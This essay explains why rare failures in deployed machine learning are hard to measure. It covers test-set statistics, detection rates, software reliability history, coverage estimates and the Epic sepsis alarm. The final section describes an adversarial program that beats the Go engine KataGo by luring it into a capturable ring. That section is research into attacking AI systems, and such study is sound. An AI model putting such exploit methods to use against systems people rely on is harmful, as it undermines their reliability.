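# Rare failures in deployed machine learning systems, and how to tell whether better training data has reduced them

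## Why a clean test record says little about rare failures

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of from rules written by a programmer. For a program that sorts photographs of skin, the training data might be 100,000 photographs, each labelled with a doctor's diagnosis. Training adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers match the labels well enough. The developers hold back some examples as a test set, which they use after training to estimate how often the program errs on cases outside its training data. If the result satisfies them, they deploy the program, which means that people begin to rely on it for real work.

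The failure rate of a deployed system is the share of uses in which it does something it must not do, such as missing a dangerous infection or driving past a stopped school bus. Some failures are so rare that a test set of ordinary size is unlikely to contain an input that would trigger one. Such failures have occurred in hospital alarms, Go programs, weather models, text filters, driverless taxis and chatbots. Developers usually respond by collecting examples of the failure and retraining the system with them. It is then hard to tell whether this worked, because a failure too rare to appear in testing before the retraining will probably not appear afterward either, even if the retraining did nothing to reduce it.

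### The rule of three

Suppose a system has a failure rate p, and each test is drawn independently from the uses it will meet in deployment. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5% solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three, and it means that n independent tests without a failure put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

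The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when many were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it for samples larger than 30. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without cutting a bile duct has shown only that the risk is probably below one in 20.

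A system that fails 3 times in 10,000 uses can still get a perfect score on a test set of 10,000 examples. If people use it 1,000 times a day, it will fail about 110 times a year. A perfect score also does little to distinguish a good system from a better one. A system that fails once in a million uses will pass all 10,000 tests 99 times in 100, so its score will nearly always be the same as that of a system that never fails.

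Most test sets also don't meet the rule's assumptions. Ten thousand video clips from fifty car journeys are not 10,000 independent trials, because clips from one journey share a road and the weather. The correct n is somewhere between fifty and 10,000. The tests must also resemble the uses, since the 3/n bound holds only for the mix of cases tested. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in the training or test data and the inputs that arrive in use. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes several ways it comes about. A system may enter conditions that its training data barely covered. Its developers may have trained it on simulations because the real events are dangerous or hard to record. Or the mix of cases may change, as when a hospital for military veterans installs an imaging system trained on data from a university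 hospital. A change of mix can increase errors even if no single case is new, because training tends to achieve a low overall error rate by allowing more errors on rare cases, and those cases may now be common.

### Waiting for a failure that somebody recognises

A clean record after deployment should be stronger evidence than a clean test because the inputs are real. How much stronger depends on exposure, the number of times when a given failure could have happened. For a car that might pass a stopped school bus, exposure is the number of stopped school buses it meets, not the number of miles it drives.

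A system that people use 1,000 times a day and that fails once in a million uses will run for 1,000 days on average, or about two years and nine months, before it fails. The chance that it gets through its first year without a failure is 69%. If people recognise one failure in ten, the average wait for the first recognised failure is 10,000 days, or a little over 27 years, and the chance of a first year with no recognised failures rises to 96%.

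The one in ten is a detection probability, the chance that someone will recognise and report a failure that has occurred. If we call this probability d, the upper bound on the failure rate after n uses without a report is 3/(nd) instead of 3/n. With d at one in ten, a million uses without a report support a bound of only 3 in 100,000, rather than 3 in a million. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool the results of medical studies, makes the same connection. When a study reports no harmful events, the guide advises readers to consider how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients took part and for how long.

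The detection probability d has been measured in few fields, but hospital care is one of them. *Hospitals did not capture half of patient harm events*, a 2025 study by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), compared the harm its reviewers found among Medicare patients with the hospitals' own records. Staff often had not regarded the missing events as harm, or said that recording them was not standard practice. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, the reviewers found 299 harm events among 770 patients, and the share that hospitals missed was 49%, down from 86% in a 2012 report by the same office. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the detection probability rose from 14% to 51%. If the true rate of harm had stayed the same, the rate recorded by hospitals would have more than tripled. A fall in detection would instead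 make an unchanged system look improved.

For medical devices that contain machine learning, the reporting system lowers d. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 such devices to 943 reports in the US regulator's failure database from 2010 to 2023. Two products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood glucose, accounted for most of the reports. The database sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. The malfunction category does not cover a device that does badly on a rare disorder or on patients unlike those in its training data. Babic and colleagues also had no figures for how often each device was used, so they could not turn the reports into rates. They suggest that the two products may stand out because their makers report diligently.

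### Showing that a change worked

To prove that a new version of a system fails less often, evaluators have to compare its failure rate with the old version's. Estimating a failure rate precisely takes many failures, whereas a single failure is enough to prove that a system can fail.

Say that developers retrain a system and hope to have halved its failure rate. They give the old version and the new one the same exposure and count the failures of each. If the retraining made no difference, any given failure is equally likely to have come from either version. If it halved the rate, two failures in three will have come from the old one. The comparison is therefore the same problem as telling a fair coin from a coin that lands heads two times in three. Suppose that the developers want an 80% chance of noticing a real halving (statisticians call this 80% power), and that they accept a 5% risk,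 counting both directions, of announcing a change when there was none. The number of failures they need in total is

N = [(1.96 × ½ + 0.84 × √(2/9)) ÷ (1/6)]² ≈ 68

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard normal values for the 5% risk and the 80% power, ½ and √(2/9) are the spreads of a single toss of the two coins, and 1/6 is the gap between a half and two thirds. Rounding up, the developers should plan for about 46 failures from the old version and 23 from the new.

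If a system fails once in a million uses, developers need about 46 million uses to see 46 failures, and they need the same number for the new version. At 1,000 uses a day, each version would take 126 years. If people recognise only one failure in ten, the developers need ten times as many uses, and they must also assume that this fraction, d, stayed the same throughout.

A larger effect is easier to detect. If the retraining had removed the failure completely, six failures from the old version and none from the new would pass the same 5% test, since a fair coin lands the same way six times in a row only about 3% of the time. The developers would need about eight million uses of each version to have an 80% chance of seeing those six failures. At 1,000 uses a day, that would still take 22 years for each version.

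Hardly anyone has this much exposure for a rare failure. The same kind of arithmetic determines how many miles a driverless car must cover before its makers can show that it is safer than a human driver, and it explains the interest in methods that estimate a failure rate without waiting for failures. Developers often test the new version on the failures they have already collected instead. A pass shows that the system now handles those inputs, as expected if it has just been trained on them. It does not show whether the failures nobody has collected have become rarer, stayed as common, or become more common.

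### Why repairing and retesting does not help enough

Engineers faced this problem in software for flying aircraft and shutting down nuclear reactors long before machine learning was common. In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined the requirement that such software fail with a probability of no more than 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ over a mission of one to ten hours. They concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no feasible amount of testing can show that software meets this requirement.

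Their model is the one behind the rule of three. Software does not wear out, so a given input either triggers a fault or does not, and the randomness comes from the environment that supplies the inputs. If each input has a chance p of causing a failure, and K inputs arrive per hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), or about 1 − e^(−Ktp). A required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight then implies a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Seeing a single failure would take, on average, that long with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. These systems are expensive, so budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

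Showing that a program has a very low failure rate can take too long even if programmers repair the faults they find and use the falling failure rate to predict the reliability of the final version. Butler and Finelli tried this kind of prediction on data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 0.98 after one bug was removed, 0.0026 after three and 0.00077 after six. A straight line fits these points fairly well on a logarithmic scale, with each repair cutting the rate to about a quarter of its previous value. A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second needs a chance of failure per input below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, which the line reaches after 23 repairs. But programmers can't repair the 23rd bug until it causes a failure, which at the predicted rate happens about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, or once in about 340,000 years. Across the six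 programs in the experiment, the predicted wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, and even these estimates assume that a line fitted to a handful of points holds far beyond them.

Another way to avoid such a long test is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs, and fail independently, two of them will fail together only about 3 times in 10¹² inputs. Butler and Finelli object that confirming independence requires observing joint failures, which takes as long as the original test. The best-known experiment, by Knight and Leveson, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) gives a reason that seems to apply to learned systems too. Some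 inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another version is more likely to fail on it.

Text filters and chatbots are easier cases, since nobody requires a chatbot to fail less than once in 10¹⁵ inputs. Faster testing also helps a great deal. In Butler and Finelli's figures, if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to a first failure under the same requirement drops to 1.3 years. Developers can often run a learned system on stored inputs much faster than users would supply them. But the stored inputs must resemble the ones that will arrive, and someone or something must still decide whether each output was right, a difficulty that Butler and Finelli also mention. For most learned systems, I expect these two conditions to limit testing well before computing time does.

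Littlewood found that an assessor can justify only modest claims about a system's reliability before it has been in use for a long time. To be 99% confident that a protection system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, an assessor must see it handle about 4,600 demands without a failure. For one failure in 10,000 demands, the number is 46,000, and engineers ran a test of that size on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. If a system that runs continuously has gone t hours without a failure, an assessor can claim only a 50:50 chance that it will run for another t hours without one.

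Longer debugging brings diminishing returns. Littlewood cites a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of testing. By the 130th failure, after 74,364 seconds of testing, it had reached 1,054 seconds. Nearly twelve times the testing had produced less than four times the reliability. Testing tends to find frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them reduces the failure rate less. A 1984 study by E. N. Adams of problem reports for large IBM systems, whose figures Littlewood reproduces, shows how widely faults can differ in how often they cause failures. Adams sorted the faults in nine products into eight classes by the average time each fault takes to cause a failure. The table gives the first product. Its last column is each class's share of faults divided by its mean time, rescaled so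 that the column totals 100%.

| Mean time for one such fault to appear | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,583 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 158 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% |

Repairing the two most active classes removes about two thirds of the failures, although those classes contain fewer than 2% of the faults. The remaining third comes from many faults that each appear at most once every 16 years. Testers can therefore make fast progress at first and then almost none, with most of the faults still in place. But if 5,000 years means running time on one machine, even a given fault of the rarest class will appear about twice a year across 10,000 machines.

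Littlewood's most serious objection to forecasting from a trend is that the last repair may have introduced a new fault. The damage from that fault has no upper limit, and the history before the repair contains no information about it. The conservative approach is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the repair. Engineers use "regression" for a failure introduced by an intended improvement. Retraining calls for more caution than an ordinary repair because a programmer may change only a few lines, while retraining can change every number in the model and affect its behavior on inputs unrelated to the new examples.

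Software can be very reliable, but there is a limit to how much reliability anyone can demonstrate before it enters service. Littlewood points to civil aircraft whose service records confirmed their engineers' claims, and to the Ariane 5 rocket, whose equally competent engineers were wrong.

### What adequate training data could mean

If testing cannot settle the matter, one could instead inspect the training data to judge whether they are adequate. "Adequate" can refer to the data's size, their coverage, the correctness of their labels, or the errors the trained system makes, and data can do well on some of these and badly on others.

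The size of the training data is its easiest property to study. Developers can plot a learning curve, which shows a system's accuracy as it is trained on more of the data. According to the National Academies report, more data will improve performance if the curve is still rising, and developers can extend the curve to estimate how much they need for a given accuracy. But this accuracy is usually an average dominated by common cases, so the curve can flatten even when the data contains no examples of a rare kind of input.

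Coverage is how much of what a system will encounter in use is represented in its data. Ordinary engineered components have written specifications, but according to the report, a learned component's specification is its training examples, which are always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the smoothness assumption that an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels. Labels can also be wrong. If an annotator forgets to draw a box around a cyclist in a street scene, the example trains the system against detecting cyclists. Even a large set of correct labels can mislead. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, presumably because the bears in its pictures so often stood in snow.

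Users care about how often a system fails in use. By that standard, training data are adequate if the trained system's failure rate in use stays below a stated limit. Inspecting the data cannot confirm this, and measuring the rate takes more operation than developers of systems with rare failures have available. As a partial remedy, the National Academies report proposes dividing the conditions of use into a catalogue of scenarios, then setting and checking an accuracy target for each. This prevents good results on motorways from hiding bad ones at crossings, and it lets testers concentrate on scenarios that seldom occur. It does not help with scenarios missing from the catalogue. The report acknowledges that detecting new kinds of input depends on the training data varying in all the important ways, and that nobody can check this before deployment.

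The data requirements in European law mostly concern coverage and correctness. Under the EU's AI Act, data for training, validating and testing a high-risk system must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, to "the best extent possible", "free of errors and ..." for the system's intended purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 10* as of July 2026. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties" and reflect the setting of use, and developers must identify gaps that prevent compliance. The article attaches no number to any of these terms and sets no limit on errors in use. It is also not yet binding. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the starting dates, following a 2026 amendment, as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The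 technical standards that would give the wording a practical meaning are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, counts one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. *Artificial Intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, still lists as a project a draft standard on measuring how representative and complete a dataset is.

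### Estimating what the data have missed

I. J. Good published a statistical answer to part of the coverage question in 1953. Suppose a delivery robot has logged 100 obstacles: 60 parked cars, 25 pedestrians, 8 bicycles, 3 dogs, and one each of a ladder, a sofa, a horse and a fallen branch. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next obstacle will be of a kind not yet in the log. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations, which gives 4/100, or 4%.

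Suppose we take one entry out of the log and treat it as the latest arrival. It would be a new kind only if no other entry shares its kind, which is true of exactly four of the 100 entries. If we did this for every entry, the one removed would be new to the rest of the log 4% of the time, and the next obstacle should be new about as often. This method doesn't require a list of the missing kinds or a guess at how many there are, but it does require the log to be a fair sample of what the robot will meet. If no kind appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, but new kinds may still appear, just as a surgeon with no complications so far may still have one.

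Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea from kinds that are absent to kinds that are scarce. They choose a threshold τ, the number of examples a kind needs to count as covered, and define the blind-spot mass as the total probability of all kinds with fewer than τ examples. With τ = 1, this is the chance that the next input is of an unseen kind. They applied the measure to motion data from wearable sensors, used to recognise activities such as walking or falling, and to 275 hospital admissions. With τ = 5, the blind-spot mass was about 95% in both. Pal and colleagues conclude that thin coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning.

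The figure is less solid than it looks. Although the paper presents the measure as a Good-Turing method, it computes its results by taking each kind's share of the sample as that kind's probability. Kinds absent from the sample then get a probability of zero. The 95% therefore describes how thinly the collected data are spread over the kinds, and it includes no estimate of what the data missed. (A Good-Turing calculation would give the same figure or a higher one, since at a threshold of five it also counts the kinds seen exactly five times.)

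The result also depends on how finely the data are sorted into kinds. The wearable data consist of 1,674 short recordings of 12 activities. The paper lists counts for five of these activities, and each has more than 120 recordings, so sorting by activity alone would leave those five far above a threshold of five. Pal and colleagues get the 95% figure after splitting the activities by fine grades of tilt and intensity. On a public benchmark, adding tilt and then intensity raised the number of kinds from 14 to 44 to 78 and increased the blind-spot mass, although the data had not changed. The hospital figure comes from sorting admissions by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code, and a coarser or finer sorting would give a different figure. The agreement between the two domains is therefore weak evidence for a general property.

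Counting the kinds requires defining them first, and if the definition omits the feature behind a failure, coverage will look good anyway. Counting bears and dogs would have shown plenty of both, but would not have measured how often snow appeared.

A system can also get a covered input wrong. Pal and colleagues write overall accuracy as (1 − B) times the accuracy on covered kinds plus B times the accuracy on the rest, where B is the blind-spot mass. Counting examples gives B but neither accuracy. A system may do well on a scarce kind that resembles a common one, and it may fail on particular inputs within a kind that has thousands of examples. Developers can look for such failures through adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a system fail and then training the system on them. The search targets the rare inputs on which a system is closest to failing, and it may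 find in an afternoon failures that would take decades to appear in ordinary use. But the inputs it finds are not a random sample of use, so counting them doesn't give a failure rate. If a second search after the training finds nothing, the system may have improved, or the search method may no longer be suited to finding the failures that remain.

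## A hospital sepsis alarm whose misses went unmeasured

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About 1.7 million adults in the United States develop it each year, and one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, also occur in many other conditions. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records software to more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a program meant to warn doctors early. It uses data from a patient's record to update a risk score between 0 and 100 several times an hour, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

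Epic had developed and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Healthcare Innovation reported that the records dated from 2013 to 2015. Because the model was proprietary, hospitals relied largely on Epic's own account of its accuracy. Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher at the University of Michigan, became curious about the model after the university's health system asked him to chair a committee on machine learning. The health system had licensed the model but had no independent evidence that it worked. In June 2021, about three years after the model's release, Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of it in *JAMA Internal Medicine*.

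### The Michigan test

The study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. NHLBI, the US government institute that supported the research, summarizes the main figures in *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model produced alerts for 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. After an alert, the patient had a 12% chance of developing sepsis during the rest of the stay, so staff would have had to examine about eight such patients to find one case.

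Epic's information sheet listed an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model gets 1, and tossing a coin gets 0.5. Tech Brew (2021) described the result as a model that is correct 63% of the time, which is a different quantity. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients and does not depend on a threshold. The share of cases an alarm misses does depend on the threshold, so a hospital cannot work it out from the AUROC alone.

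### Why nobody had counted the misses

The model missed more than five sepsis cases a day at one hospital, so these failures were not rare. At that rate, an old version would produce in nine days the 46 failures that the earlier calculation required to detect a halving of the failure rate. The problem was the low detection probability, because hardly anyone could recognise a miss.

If an alarm goes off for a patient without sepsis, a nurse or doctor examines the patient and can often tell that the alarm was wrong. If it doesn't go off for a patient who has sepsis, no alert prompts staff to investigate, and the miss is found only if someone compares the model's earlier scores with the doctors' later diagnosis. Hospitals have no reason to do this during ordinary treatment.

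Doctors also caught many of the cases themselves. About 60% of the patients the model missed still received antibiotics in time, according to Healthcare Innovation. To the staff, these patients had received the right care, and there was no incident to report.

To count misses, a hospital first has to decide what counts as sepsis, since no single test settles the diagnosis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters. A definition common in research gave 5,832 cases, the one from the federal programme that grades hospitals on sepsis care gave 2,366, and one for public health surveillance gave 3,881. An alarm that stays silent for a patient can therefore be wrong under one definition and correct under another.

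A single hospital's results are also a poor guide to the model's performance elsewhere. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained each hospital's figures. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worst at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of encounters, and best at the two where it was least common. Patel and colleagues pooled these results with two Michigan studies and got an AUROC of 0.65, well below Epic's range.

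### An alarm that follows the doctors

Epic had trained the model to predict cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis. It set the start of each case at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh objected that this amounts to predicting when clinicians will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

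The model's inputs made this worse. They included antibiotic prescriptions, which doctors often write because they already suspect an infection. A model can therefore score well by raising its estimate of a patient's risk after a doctor has acted. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the answer. The resulting alert may be correct without giving the doctor any new information.

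*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such late predictions. The researchers took 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and found the time of the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which may mean that a doctor suspects sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then evaluated the same model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

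| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance on the predictions that could have told doctors something new. Part of the fall in its performance is due to patients' records containing less information early in a stay. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a drop of 0.15 for Epic's model. Leakage therefore probably accounts for some of the drop in Epic's AUROC, and thin records for much of the rest.

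The 2021 study's figures support the same conclusion. The model flagged 843 sepsis cases, including 183 in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time. It missed roughly 680 other cases in which antibiotics were late. It therefore flagged about 21% of the patients whom doctors were slow to treat, who most needed a warning, but about 39% of those treated promptly. Alerts are unlikely to have caused the prompt treatment, because the study excluded stays in which the alarm could have alerted staff.

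This pattern can also make an alarm seem more reliable than it is, because a doctor who suspects sepsis and then sees an alert has some reason to think the alarm works. In 2023 another group of researchers concluded that the model seemed to predict sepsis "long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis", as Becker's Hospital Review reported. Epic replied that its model had been the most accurate of the scoring systems in that study, which could be true even if its predictions came late.

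### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. It told Healthcare IT News that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold and had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that Epic also said the researchers had defined sepsis differently from the company and had ignored two published studies of the model.

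The objection about the threshold does not explain the misses, because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but could only have increased the 67% miss rate. The researchers' threshold, a score of 6, was also within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8, and Kamran and colleagues report that Michigan's hospital used the same score for its real alerts. The objection about definitions is stronger. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, although he thought its definition was too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals.

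Some evidence was also favourable. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the original model. But that study identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts led staff to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if the alerts had saved no one.

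Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version combines many small decision trees, whereas the original was a weighted sum of risk factors. Its training labels follow Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of failing organs. Hospitals can also train it on their own past patients. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern US, Epic supplied the design and the list of inputs. The hospitals matched those inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters. Local training is a direct response to distribution shift, since a hospital's past patients should resemble its future ones more closely than patients from three other health systems do.

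### Whether the revision reduced the misses

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of the two versions. It covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had trained the new version on their own data. Both versions scored the same patients, and at each site the researchers set each version's threshold so that it flagged 60% of the sepsis cases. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, depending on the site, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's.

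This shows fewer false alarms but cannot show fewer misses, because both thresholds were set to miss 40% of cases. However, the new version also ranked patients better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it performed better at every threshold. A hospital that accepted as many false alarms as before could therefore lower its threshold and catch more cases. Whether hospitals now catch more cases depends on the thresholds they use. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold might miss far more patients than it expected.

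The 60% also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour of care if a blood count was not yet available, and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and between 10% and 20% at the other sites. If these patients count as misses, the new version caught between 42% and 54% of cases instead of 60%. Some of them may have been visibly ill on arrival, so an alarm might have added little, but a hospital would still need to know that the model does not cover them.

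Two other studies ran the new version without showing staff the scores. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 9 caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, with alerts on 21% of encounters. The original model at Michigan had caught 33%, with alerts on 18%. These results are hard to compare because the Michigan study defined sepsis differently, and because about two thirds of the Mass General Brigham encounters were emergency visits by patients who went home, few of whom have sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are more like Michigan's inpatients, a threshold of 18 caught 69% of cases, with alerts on 36% of encounters.

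The other silent test used the version without local training. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied that version to 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. At the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation, it flagged 62% of the 1,049 sepsis cases and missed the other 399. About one in seven flagged patients had sepsis.

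Tuttle and colleagues also found that the alarm's measured performance depended heavily on how they evaluated it. The usual method takes one score per hospital stay. They used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else, which gave an AUROC of 0.86. But doctors see alerts as they arrive, without knowing whether or when sepsis will begin. When the researchers tested at each hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

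Hospitals often deal with so many alerts by muting them for several hours after the first, as Wong and colleagues recommend. But in Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, muting alerts for eight hours reduced the AUROC further, to 0.53. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger false alerts early on, so the alarm is muted when sepsis develops. A hospital could therefore cause more misses by muting alerts, without changing the model.

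The revised model does much better than the original on leakage. Its AUROC at the four health systems remained between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC under Sepsis-3 when they removed predictions made after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But removing those made after a lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, which is still far above chance.

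The warnings may nevertheless come too late to change treatment. At Mass General Brigham, the median warning came 3.4 hours before sepsis began under Sepsis-3. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model can warn several hours before that onset and still be slower than a doctor who has the relevant facts, although doctors on a busy ward may not have them.

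The revised model probably misses fewer cases than the original for the same number of false alarms. The size of the reduction is uncertain, and none of these evaluations shows that the new version saves lives.

### Judging the outcome separately from the alarm

Wong and colleagues write that US health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them internally. Mass General Brigham and the Boston hospitals in Tuttle and colleagues' study did test the new version silently, but they have researchers available to do this. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

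Testing an alarm silently on local records prevents its alerts from influencing the diagnoses used to judge it. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected if a doctor has taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, so the patient may meet the definition, and the alert may count as correct, partly because of the alert itself. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since staff at their four sites could see the new version's alerts. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alarm for patient care.

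Even with silent testing, the definition does not count patients as cases if nobody treated them for sepsis. If the doctors and the alarm both miss a patient with sepsis, the evaluation counts the alarm's silence as correct. To find these patients, doctors have to read the records themselves, without seeing the model's scores. Dutta and colleagues checked their data and definitions against 35 randomly chosen records. Even if all 35 had been right, the error rate could still be up to about 9% by the rule of three.

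To find cases that everyone missed, a hospital would need to sample patients who had neither an alert nor treatment. If its doctors read 1,000 such records and found no sepsis, the true share of these patients with sepsis would probably be below 0.3%. In a hospital with 30,000 such patients a year, that could still mean up to 90 missed cases annually.

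## The weakness in champion-level Go programs and three attempts to remove it

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. The strongest programs learn by self-play, playing millions of games against themselves. A neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is winning. Before each move, the program uses these estimates to search through possible continuations, adding about one position to the search with each "visit". Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search ranked highest and the winner of each game.

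In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. David Wu published KataGo, an open-source program, in 2019, and many professionals later practised against it and used it for analysis. By 2022 it needed only about 128 visits per move to be stronger than any human. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that played like a novice but beat KataGo in 97% of games. The paper first appeared in November 2022, more than six years after AlphaGo's win, with a simpler attack. The attack that made it famous followed within weeks.

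### How the cyclic attack works

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo plays black with 1,600 visits per move. The attacker opens with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the attacker starts a small group in one quarter of the board, where it looks lost. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. From move 74 the attacker slowly encloses the ring from the outside. Until move 189 KataGo could save the ring with moves that a human beginner might find, but it plays elsewhere, and the attacker captures the ring and wins. In such games KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

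In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suggested that the network has learned to judge whether a group is safe by something like following its stones in every direction and adding up liberties until the stones run out. On a large ring the stones never run out, so the same liberties are counted repeatedly and the group looks very safe. Wu calls this an oversimplification, but it fits an experiment by Wang and colleagues. They changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring but left the position otherwise almost the same, and the evaluations of many KataGo versions changed dramatically.

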